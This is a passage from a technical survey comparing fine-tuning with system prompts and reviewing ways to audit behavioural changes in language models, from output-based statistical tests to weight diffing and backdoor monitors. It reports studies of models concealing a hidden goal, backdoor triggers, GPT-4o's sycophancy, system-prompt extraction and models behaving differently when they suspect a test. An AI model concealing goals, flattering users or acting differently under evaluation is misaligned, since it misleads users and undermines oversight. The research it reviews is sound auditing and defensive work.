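A fair test of generalisation gives a model the same information through training and through the context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, did this mainly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned it on a set of invented facts or put the set into its context, using only an eighth of the documents when the set was very large. They tested it on statements that followed from the facts but didn't appear among them.

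One dataset tested the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A. The training sentences gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, such as the director of a made-up film. In the test, the researchers gave the model the description and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right name and three wrong ones. With the dataset in context, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

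The dataset also contained other celebrities whose names did come after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always preferred those names, whatever the description. Its near-zero, below-chance score therefore partly reflects what it learned about which names come last, and doesn't show that it stored nothing about the right person.

On other datasets the gap was smaller:

- When the facts were comparisons between nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the context still worked better for reversals, but by less.
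- On syllogisms (all glon are yomp, all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp), fine-tuning did better than chance and the context did much better. Fine-tuning may have got some right through word association alone.
- In a set of 2,200 short articles about a connected system of 110 categories, fine-tuning managed some reversals, perhaps because other facts offered a second route to the answer. For categories about which the articles gave only one fact, the context hardly helped.

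Lampinen and colleagues could also fix most of the fine-tuned model's failures. They had a model read the training data in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, then added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set often worked better than putting the original data in context. So the plain fine-tuned model's failures come from both the form of its training data and the limits of fine-tuning. The main experiments used one model from 2024 and mostly nonsense words, so the size of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting may differ for a current model and real facts.

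The result affects which questions an auditor needs to ask. Suppose the bank trained its assistant on the sentence "The Gold account is the only one with free overdrafts." The assistant might describe the Gold account correctly and still give the wrong answer when a customer asks which account has free overdrafts. An auditor who asks only that question may wrongly conclude that the sentence had no effect. If the sentence were in the system prompt instead, it would probably matter much less whether the question named the account or the free overdrafts.

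Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, approached the gap from the other side. They prepared a model so that a later fine-tuning step on a passage c would have the same effect as putting c in the prompt. For a question q, they wanted

p(· | q; θ − η∇L(c; θ)) ≈ p(· | c, q; θ₀)

The left side is the model after one training step on the passage, given only the question. The right side is the original model θ₀, given both the passage and the question. The preparation adjusts θ over many passages and questions until the two sides are close.

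On questions about encyclopedia passages, Llama 3.2 1B answered 47.3% correctly after one training step on the passage. The preparation raised this to 58.6%, closing about 28% of the gap to the prompted model's 87.7%. These figures come from a variant that used the correct answers as targets, but imitating the prompted model gave very similar results. Restricting the step to a LoRA adapter raised the score to 72.0%, perhaps by reducing overfitting.

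The improvement depended on the preparation text and on how many passages the model took in at once. A model prepared on ordinary encyclopedia text gained almost nothing on the question-answering task, scoring 47.8% or 48.0% depending on the procedure. When the model that had improved took in 16 passages at once, its score fell from 57.2% to 39.6%, below the 42.6% of an unprepared model. Even a model prepared for 16 passages scored only 46.6%. So gradient steps can partly imitate prompting, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do so by default.

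### The same task taught both ways

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) used several methods to teach Qwen2.5-0.5B six simple tasks, including giving a word's opposite, translating a word into French and adding seven to a number. The model received the same 16 examples of a task either in its prompt or as training data. Without the examples, it scored 0.3% on average.

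In Skianis and Likas's tests, prompting, training and direct weight editing look interchangeable on scores alone. With the examples in the prompt, the model scored 89.3%. After training, with only the query in its context, it scored 86.5% when every weight could change, 87.9% with LoRA, 88.0% with context distillation and 88.2% with a rank-1 update to one matrix. Larger models also edited the weights directly, without training, and the edits that Claude Fable 5.1 completed averaged 88.5%.

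When the query was reworded as a question and answer instead of an input and output, the prompted model still scored 89%, but the rank-1 fine-tune fell to 48% and Fable's edits to 13%. The edits had mostly tied the new behaviour to the exact format of the original query. In another condition, the researchers showed the editing models four wordings and told them that all four would be scored. The average score across wordings then rose from 32% to 78%, compared with 88% for prompting, while the score on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%.

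They also tried a fixed rank-1 patch based on Dherin and colleagues' formula, but the patch averaged only 13% on the original wording. They tuned little beyond its layer and strength, so a better version may be possible. Still, a low score would be expected if each token needs its own patch.

All six tasks are narrow skills, and a character trait such as flattery may behave differently. The experiments on subliminal learning are more relevant to traits, because one model acquired a preference for cats from a prompt and another acquired it from training. But the training data never mentioned cats, so those experiments can't show whether a prompt or direct training instils the trait more widely. A better test would prompt one model to flatter and train another on flattering answers, adjusting them until both flattered equally often on one set of questions. It would then compare the two models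 on other subjects and in other languages.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI used both a prompt edit and a change of weights to deal with one problem. An update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, to the point of validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

- OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday.
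- By Sunday 27 April it was clear to the company that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly.
- On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that training had caused the problem. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The Sunday edit therefore used a prompt to counteract a problem in the weights. OpenAI gave no figures for how well the edit worked, but it later replaced the model, so it presumably didn't consider the edit sufficient.

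OpenAI restored the model in a day because it still had the old weights and didn't need to train anything. It spread the work over that day to keep the service stable. If the bank overwrote last month's fine-tuned model with a worse one, it would have to repeat the training, and the resulting model would be similar but not identical to the one it lost.

Outsiders can't easily separate the effects of the two remedies, the prompt edit and the model rollback. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt both before and after the rollback, and according to Fortune (2025) compared them to find wording that could have caused the flattery. But the weights changed over the same period, and OpenAI had edited the prompt to counteract the flattery. A suspicious line in the earlier prompt might have made the flattery worse, but comparing the two texts can't show how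 much. Measuring that would require running both prompts on both versions of the model, which only OpenAI could do.

OpenAI's own tests had missed the flattery in its GPT‑4o update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine both its training techniques and its system prompts.

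### Cost, control and visibility

Writing a prompt takes almost no computation, but the model has to process it in every conversation. Processing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so fine-tuning on 50 million tokens takes about as much as processing 150 million tokens of prompt. If a 1,000-token prompt could do the same job, a deployer would use that much computation only after 150,000 conversations. Storing and reusing the processed prompt reduces the computation further. Saving computation is therefore rarely a reason for a small deployer to prefer fine-tuning, though limited space in the context may be.

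Training and prompts can also push a model toward opposite behaviors. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a system prompt that assigned it a goal, such as booking American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and ordered it to keep the goal secret. When they asked it directly about the goal, it always denied having it. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answers a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was right.

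After this training, the model almost always admitted to the hidden goal, and it falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases. Its admissions scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of hidden goals admitted with the share of admissions that were correct, while the original model scored zero. The training conversations contained no hidden goals and no orders to conceal anything, so a narrow habit of admitting mistakes overrode an explicit instruction in the prompt. The model still pursued the hidden goal about as often as before.

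Part of the new honesty may have been disobedience of the system prompt. In 247 test cases where a system instruction conflicted with a user's request, GPT-4.1 followed the system instruction 72% of the time before the training and 61% afterwards. Li and colleagues traced the drop to training the model to give wrong answers, and they doubt that it explains most of the new honesty. The drop matters to the bank regardless, because fine-tuning for one purpose weakened the system prompt's control over the model's other behavior.

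The table compares fine-tuning with system prompts on six properties.

| | Fine-tuning | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Lasts without any text in the context: 86.5–88.2% on six tasks with no examples given (Skianis and Likas) | Lasts only while the text is there: 89.3% with examples in the prompt, 0.3% without (same study) |
| Reach | Can spread to unrelated subjects, as in emergent misalignment, yet fail on reversed facts (Lampinen and colleagues) | Handles reversed facts better (same study) and new wordings too (Skianis and Likas) |
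| Reversibility | Requires the old weights; restoring GPT-4o took about 24 hours (OpenAI) | Requires only an edit; OpenAI made one on the night before the GPT-4o rollback began |
| Cost | Training once, with no extra text to process later (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas) | Time and memory with every use, and a limit on length (same study) |
| Visibility | Outsiders learned of GPT-4o's new reward signal only when OpenAI described it | Readable if published, and sometimes extractable, as a hacker claimed for GPT-4o (Fortune) |
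| Resistance to contrary input | Trained honesty overrode a system prompt's order to conceal (Li and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt over a conflicting user in 72% of cases (same study) |

The two cells in the last row can't be compared directly because they describe different conflicts. In one, training prevailed over a system prompt, and in the other, a system prompt prevailed over a user. Neither experiment tested the same contrary user request against both a trained behaviour and a prompted one. Training is probably harder for a user to override, since a user can't remove it from the context or argue about which instruction ranks higher. But the 48% score under new wording suggests that a small fine-tune can fail even when no one is trying to override it.

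### Training with an instruction in place

Developers often fine-tune a model with an instruction in its context, and the wording of that instruction can affect what the model learns. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each training run used 10,000 examples and one fixed instruction. Choi then tested the models with ten other wordings of the instruction and measured the standard deviation of their ranking quality.

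In Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, training reduced this variation by 54% to 71%. This is compatible with the fragile fine-tunes of Skianis and Likas because their models trained on 16 examples with no instruction, while Choi's models trained on far more examples and always received a description of the task.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the effect of fine-tuning depended on the instruction used in training. The variation fell from 0.0126 to 0.0086 after training with a short instruction and rose to 0.0189 after training with a detailed one. The difference between these two changes was statistically reliable, but neither change was reliable alone. Mistral-7B, a model from another family, didn't show this pattern. So if the bank fine-tunes with one system prompt and later rewrites it, the assistant might handle the new version better or worse than the original model would.

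Inoculation prompting deliberately uses the interaction between prompting and fine-tuning. Two groups, led by Daniel Tan and Nevan Wichers, described the technique in 2025. A developer who has to train a model on data with an unwanted trait adds a system prompt that asks for the trait during training, then removes the prompt afterwards. The model then shows less of the trait than if it had been trained on the same data without the prompt. The technique can also reduce emergent misalignment.

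The groups suggest that training changes the weights less because the prompt already produces the trait. This is plausible because a training step pushes up a correct token's score less when the token is already probable. If the first token of a sales pitch has a probability of 20%, the gradient for its score is −0.8. If a prompt telling the model to sell raises the probability to 95%, the gradient is only −0.05, one-sixteenth as large.

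The same reasoning implies that a prompt can also suppress a trait the developer wants. Li and colleagues found this when they repeated their honesty training with different system prompts in place. They then questioned the models, without those prompts, about the hidden goals in four tasks:

- With a prompt to admit factual errors during training, the models revealed nothing about the hidden goal in two of the four tasks. When the researchers also gave the models a harmless cover story to offer instead, they revealed nothing in three.
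- With a prompt describing an uncompromisingly honest character, the models revealed more than after ordinary honesty training in two tasks.
- With a prompt forbidding the admission of errors, the models revealed more in only one task.

The explanation fits the first result but doesn't fit the other two well. A prompt for an honest character should also have made honest answers more likely and left the model less to learn, yet it sometimes strengthened the effect. A prompt that opposed the training answers made little difference, although it should have left the most to learn. The model may also learn when the behaviour applies. After training under a narrow order to admit errors, its honesty may depend on that order, while a broad description of an honest character may connect the same answers to honesty in general. Li and colleagues don't test this possibility. They conclude that developers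 would probably have to tune such prompts case by case.

A prompt used only during training can therefore affect a deployed model even if it appears in neither the current system prompt nor the answers in the training file. Suppose the bank trained the assistant on its sales-heavy transcripts with the instruction "promote the savings account", then removed that line. The assistant might seem neutral in ordinary tests but start selling again when a later system prompt contains a similar instruction. An auditor should ask for the exact text that preceded each training example and test the fine-tuned model with that text, with the current prompt, and with no prompt.

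## Testing for a change in behaviour from outputs alone

A regulator without access to the bank's weights, prompt or transcripts can still put the same questions to the assistant and to the regulator's own copy of the original model. It can then use a two-sample test to judge whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

### How many prompts it takes

Both systems draw their answers at random, so the two sets will differ somewhat even if the bank changed nothing. The auditor starts from the null hypothesis that both systems have the same distribution of answers, and works out how large a difference chance alone would produce. At a 5% significance level, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none. The test's power is the probability that it will detect a real change.

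Take refusals of harmful requests. If the original model refuses at rate p and the modified one at rate p′, the number of prompts each model needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p − p′)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For a fall from 95% to 90%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 prompts per model. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% would take more than 8,000. The regulator can query its own copy of the original model as often as it likes, so it can measure the 95% rate almost exactly. It then needs only about 185 prompts to the assistant to detect a fall to 90%.

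Rare behaviours are much harder to find. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a behaviour, an auditor needs about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Whoever reads the answers must also notice the wrong one. If an attacker chose a meaningless string of characters as the trigger, random prompts may never contain it. Investigator agents, which choose each question based on earlier answers, may search more efficiently.

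With enough prompts, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The bank fine-tuned its model to change it, so a test that shows only that the answers differ tells the regulator little. The regulator needs to know whether a particular behaviour has changed by more than an acceptable amount.

### A test with a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) built a test that uses only model outputs in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The auditor sends each prompt to both the original and the modified model, and a scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions of scores is at most a tolerance ε. Changes in wording that don't affect the scores don't count as a change in behaviour.

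Evidence accumulates as in a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The auditor begins with an imaginary wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Here b and b′ are the scores of the original and modified models' answers. The function φ is a small neural network, trained only on earlier answers, whose outputs stay between −q and q for some q below one half. The distance between the models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any such network could reach. If the null hypothesis is true, the numerator therefore averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε), so the wealth doesn't grow on average.

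A 1939 result by Jean Ville implies that, under the null hypothesis, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An auditor who reports a change when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they check. Repeating an ordinary 5% test raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%. An auditor who ran one after every 100 answers, up to 2,000, would raise a false alarm about 25% of the time.

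To test for a change in refusals, φ could be 0.2 for a refusal and −0.2 for any other answer. With zero tolerance, the wealth then changes only when exactly one model refuses. It is multiplied by 1.4 if only the original model refuses and by 0.6 if only the modified one does. If the original model refuses 95% of prompts and the modified one 90%, and their refusals are independent, these cases make up 9.5% and 4.5% of prompts. The wealth grows by about 0.9% per prompt and typically reaches 20 after about 330 prompts. Allowing refusals to fall by one percentage point (ε = 0.004 with these bets) raises the number of prompts to about 600. Allowing two points raises it to about 3,000, unless the auditor also makes smaller bets.

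Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open-weight models of seven to eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned away each model's safety behaviour, saved ten versions of each, and scored the toxicity of the answers. With up to 2,000 prompts, they detected the versions of Llama 3 8B closest to the original almost 80% of the time. More heavily changed versions took fewer prompts to detect, often only hundreds. When they compared a model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%.

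They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, and its average toxicity rose. They set the tolerance to the shift that different sampling settings cause, and detected all five versions every time. One version, trained on describing code, spotting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a model deliberately fine-tuned to refuse less.

At two tolerance settings, one model produced 3 false alarms in 24 runs, above the guaranteed maximum rate of 5%. This is probably due to chance or an imprecise estimate of the true distance. If the true rate were 5%, three or more false alarms in 24 runs would occur about 12% of the time (the paper gives 8.6%, which is the probability of exactly three).

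The test depends on a good scoring function, and nobody has a reliable one for behaviours such as deception. Richter and colleagues also say that the test isn't designed to find backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only with a particular trigger. The regulator's concern about the savings account is easier to score. The regulator could rate how strongly each answer recommends the account, and set the tolerance to the largest increase it considers acceptable.

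### Which questions carry the signal

The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. In work published in May 2026, Helm and colleagues wrote two sets of questions for each of three classification tasks. The "signal" questions touched on the difference between the systems, and the "orthogonal" questions were meant to avoid it.

Helm and colleagues asked every system the same questions and used an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector. They used the distances between these vectors to place each system as a point in a space of a few dimensions. They then trained a classifier on the points for systems with known labels. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on unseen systems when it used only signal questions, where guessing would be right about half the time.

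| What differed | Signal questions | 1 question | 10 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapters trained with or without posts about politics | Politics and government | 70% | 80% | 88% |
| A sentence favouring "time-tested, natural approaches", or a neutral one | Requests for recommendations | 61% | 75% | 96% |
| Access to restricted company documents, or public ones only | Company finance and staff matters | 83% | 99% | 100% |

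If a share ρ of questions cannot reveal the difference, the chance that m random questions all miss it is ρᵐ. Helm and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.69 for the document task, so ten random questions would all miss the difference about 2.4% of the time. They estimated ρ from the labelled systems' answers, without using the questions' topics. Questions chosen this way worked better than random ones, but not as well as those they had written for the purpose.

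Even the orthogonal questions, such as trivia, separated the systems better than chance. Helm and colleagues infer that truly uninformative questions are rare. In the system-prompt task, however, they generated the rest of the prompts separately for the two groups, so differences beyond the one sentence might explain the result instead.

Questions about where to keep spare money should reveal more about the bank's assistant than questions about opening hours. The regulator could build the labelled comparison systems that the method needs from the original model, but only if it already suspected a change specific enough to build into them.

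### Whether an API serves the model it names

A customer who uses a model through a company's API usually can't see what runs behind it. The provider might compress the weights to save money, add a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text), or fine-tune the model without saying so. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a two-sample test that compares whole answers and needs no scoring function.

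Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), depends on how similar answers are within each set and between the sets:

MMD = E[k(y₁, y₂)] + E[k(y₁′, y₂′)] − 2E[k(y, y′)]

Answers without a prime come from the reference model, and those with a prime come from the API. The function k counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose answers are one word long, and the reference model answers "yes" 80% of the time and the API 60%, with "no" otherwise. Two reference answers match 68% of the time, two API answers 52%, and one of each 56%. The MMD is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08, and it would be zero if the distributions were equal. To see whether chance could produce a value this large, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the MMD.

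This choice of k compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how the positions combine. If one model answered "Paris, France" half the time and "Rome, Italy" the other half, and another model split its answers evenly between "Paris, Italy" and "Rome, France", the MMD would be zero. Such cases seem unlikely in practice, and the simple comparison worked better on small samples than more thorough comparisons did. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of code more than half the time, even though the prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia passages.

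In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one a particular Llama model at a particular company. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the outputs of its Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's version as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, were. Together AI passed every test, as did two other providers. Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together AI, and the paper discloses this connection. Failing the test doesn't mean a model is worse. On programming problems, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

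*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers to competition mathematics and advanced science questions that differed statistically from the official models' answers. According to the paper, passing the test wouldn't certify a service as honest, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

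### Watching for unannounced changes

An API may change after it passes a test, so an auditor may want to test it every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, calculated that hourly model equality testing would cost about $146 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for their own method. Their method sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and records the log probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely tokens. The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because of how servers group their work, so the method compares averages over many requests.

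Reading probabilities counts as grey-box access under Casper and colleagues' definition, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, offered it. Where probabilities are available, they make the test much more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or deleting weights. Their method, which uses probabilities, reached an AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for model equality testing. A short test of algebra questions came close, at 0.878, so the main advantage of their method over that test is its lower cost.

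LoRA fine-tuning was the hardest change to detect with any method. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the much smaller changes LoRA made to the weights. But they trained their adapters with a learning rate of 0.000001, a hundredth of the rate Helm and colleagues used, so adapters in real products may be easier to detect.

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. At a 5% significance level, hourly tests (8,760 a year) would produce about 438 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Chauvin and colleagues, who monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025, therefore reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and none at OpenAI. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, but most of the endpoints served such models.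 Lambda and Nebius told them that they couldn't share details of the changes, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

For APIs that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduced B3IT, a method that looks for "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. Many APIs let users set a temperature T, which divides the tokens' scores before the model converts them into probabilities. If two tokens are exactly tied and an update raises one score by 0.01, that token's probability at T = 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a very large sample to detect. At T = 0.01 it rises to 73%, which a few dozen answers can reveal. The paper reports accuracy comparable with methods that use token probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

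Providers could defeat this kind of monitoring by recognising the auditor's requests and answering them from an unchanged model. Chauvin and colleagues think the risk to a provider's reputation makes this unattractive. A regulator investigating suspected deception shouldn't rely on that, and could vary its prompts and accounts to avoid being recognised.

### Why the cause may stay hidden

Chauvin and colleagues' method can detect a change but doesn't show whether it came from new weights, a new system prompt, different documents or different hardware. In one case, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converted tokens to text. Helm and colleagues' classifiers each separate two groups that differ in a known way, and none is used to determine whether a system's unusual answers come from an adapter,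 a prompt or a document.

For some modifications, no set of questions could settle the matter. Suppose the bank used context distillation to train the effect of its prompt into the weights, and the training worked perfectly. The new model without the prompt would then have the same distribution of answers to every question as the old model with it:

p(y | x; θ′, no prompt) = p(y | x; θ, s′)

In practice, distillation is imperfect, so traces may remain. For example, a trained behaviour might fail when a request is reworded, while a prompted one would persist, as in Skianis and Likas's experiments. But this is a tendency seen on a few narrow tasks, and the regulator couldn't tell from one odd answer which method the bank had used.

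The timing of a change is often more useful. If hourly monitoring shows that the assistant changed between two and three o'clock on a Tuesday, the regulator can ask the bank what it deployed in that hour. An auditor with access to both sets of weights could compare the models' logits (the scores used to compute token probabilities) and rule out some explanations directly.

### When a model suspects a test

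All these methods depend on a system answering the auditor as it would answer anyone else, an assumption that is becoming less reliable. Apollo Research (2026) noted in May that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all voiced suspicions during evaluations that they were being tested. It expects more capable models to be better at concealing such suspicions, so evaluators who read a model's written reasoning may find fewer signs of them even as the problem grows. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that in tests before release, several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

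A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to an audit only if it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript, and a judge then scored it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of transcripts scored high enough to indicate that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

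Comparing the original and fine-tuned models doesn't solve the problem of models behaving differently when a request looks like a test. If both behave well on such requests, the regulator will find no difference, even if the fine-tuned one treats real customers worse. Fine-tuning might also make a model more or less likely to classify a request as a test, which could produce a difference in the test results that customers would never see.

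The 430 harmful requests in the refusal example would look like a test to almost any reader. The bank could do better by replaying real customer conversations through both versions of the model. The regulator could write its questions in the style of ordinary customers and spread them over many accounts. It could also send some questions twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without, and measure how much the answers change.

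## Comparing the inside of a model before and after fine-tuning

If the bank hands over its fine-tuned weights, the regulator no longer has to guess the right questions to ask. It already has the original open-weight model, so it can compare the two models' weights and activations, which researchers call model diffing. This is most attractive for behaviours that appear only after a trigger phrase, because the weights that produce them are in the file whether or not anyone types the phrase. But fully fine-tuning a model with four billion parameters produces four billion small differences, and no single difference means anything to a reader. Every diffing method has to reduce them to something readable, such as a list of words, and may lose the important part.

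### The main directions of a weight change

A weight matrix W turns an input vector a into Wa. After fine-tuning, the output for the same input differs by ΔW a, where ΔW = W′ − W. Singular value decomposition splits this change into simple parts:

ΔW a = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

In each part, vᵢ is a pattern in the input, and vᵢ · a measures how strongly the input matches it. The part adds the direction uᵢ to the matrix's output, scaled by that match and by the singular value σᵢ. The vectors all have length one, so the parts with the largest σᵢ are the largest changes. For example, if ΔW has the rows (3, 4) and (0, 0), it has one part, with σ = 5, v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (1, 0). The input (0.6, 0.8) matches v exactly and shifts the output by (5, 0), while the input (0.8, −0.6) leaves the output unchanged because it is perpendicular to v.

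A real weight difference has thousands of parts, and Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) argue in *Watch the Weights* that the largest ones correspond to newly learned behaviours. They use the last matrix of each attention block and MLP, and keep the top 20 output directions u from each. They then run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Their monitor then flags any later conversation with a similarity outside a recorded range, and widens that range to include it.

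False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more conversations. Among n similar conversations in random order, the last has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this upper bound falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations.

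Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors, most of which make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. The 2025 conference abstract for *Watch the Weights* reports stopping up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate under 1.2%, and a later version reports a rate below 1%. In that version, the monitor caught 93% to 100% of triggered answers for eight of nine kinds of backdoored model, but only 67% for the ninth, whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations. The monitor did much better in a second run with different trigger words.

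These figures describe a monitor on a running system, which can flag a trigger only when someone uses it. For an audit, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each of three published chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations at the extremes of each direction. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in OLMo 7B. Qwen did use emoji most often, in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 6% for Llama and 26% for OLMo. None of OLMo's directions concerned politics, although 1.7% to 3.7% of the sampled fine-tuning data did. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this data may have had little effect on behaviour, but the method may also have missed its effect.

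The bank could replay a year of customer conversations this way and would have a fair chance of noticing the sales talk, but it wouldn't find a backdoor whose trigger no customer had typed.

### Reading the directions as words

An auditor can also turn a direction into words without running any conversations. A model's last step is to compare its final activation with a stored vector for every token and give the best matches the highest scores. The logit lens applies this step to a direction from an earlier layer. If fine-tuning made a layer write a direction that scores highest for "whale", the model probably learned something about whales. The logit lens is crude because it ignores what the remaining layers would do to the direction. Newer Jacobian lenses first multiply the direction by a matrix that estimates the average effect of those layers.

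In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M many times, sometimes with a backdoor that made generated code contact a different web host. A script condensed the change in weights into one page of affected words, which a language model read along with a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. One row might show that fine-tuning made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test", the ending of every host name in the example tasks.

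The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief said that the change of host was intended, the language model flagged only 1 of the 47. The brief makes the method more useful to a regulator, because the bank intended most of its changes. The false positive rate of 2.2% would still be a problem if backdoors were rare. If 100 of 10,000 updates had backdoors, the language model would find about 85 and wrongly flag about 217 clean updates.

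The method missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters and all 12 full fine-tunes whose backdoor changed one character of the host name. A short script that applied fixed rules to the same page did almost as well as the language model, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The language model did better when Bulut instead ran both versions on six example tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. With that list, it flagged 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters.

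### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, have the fine-tuned model itself answer questions about what changed. Simply asking it rarely works, so they first train a LoRA adapter for the purpose, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. They make n practice fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known answer yᵢ to a question q, such as "What topic were you trained on?" If Δᵢ is the weight difference of practice model i and A is the adapter's change to the weights, training minimises

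L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | q; θ + Δᵢ + A)

The same A must produce a different answer for each practice model, so it has to use the information in Δᵢ. The auditor then adds A to an unfamiliar fine-tune of the same base model and asks the question q.

In the main test, each of 4,760 models favoured a different topic, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of the models and tested it on the other 100, without using their codes. Its answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.38 when another language model guessed the topic from each model's answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter also worked on kinds of trigger that were absent from the models it was trained on. Those models were all rank-1 LoRA fine-tunes, but the adapter worked on higher ranks too. On full fine-tunes, it still performed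 well for Gemma3-4B but did worse for Qwen3-4B.

Every one of the 100 test models had a hidden topic, so the score doesn't measure false positives. An adapter trained only on models with hidden topics might report one in a model that has none. Each adapter also learned to answer only one fixed question. To check whether the bank's assistant favours a product, the regulator would probably have to make thousands of new practice models, each favouring some product.

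### The Activation Difference Lens

A change in the weights also changes the activations, and an auditor can compare these on any text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that even text unrelated to the fine-tuning is enough. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, begins by running both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. At the middle layer, it takes the average difference for each position j:

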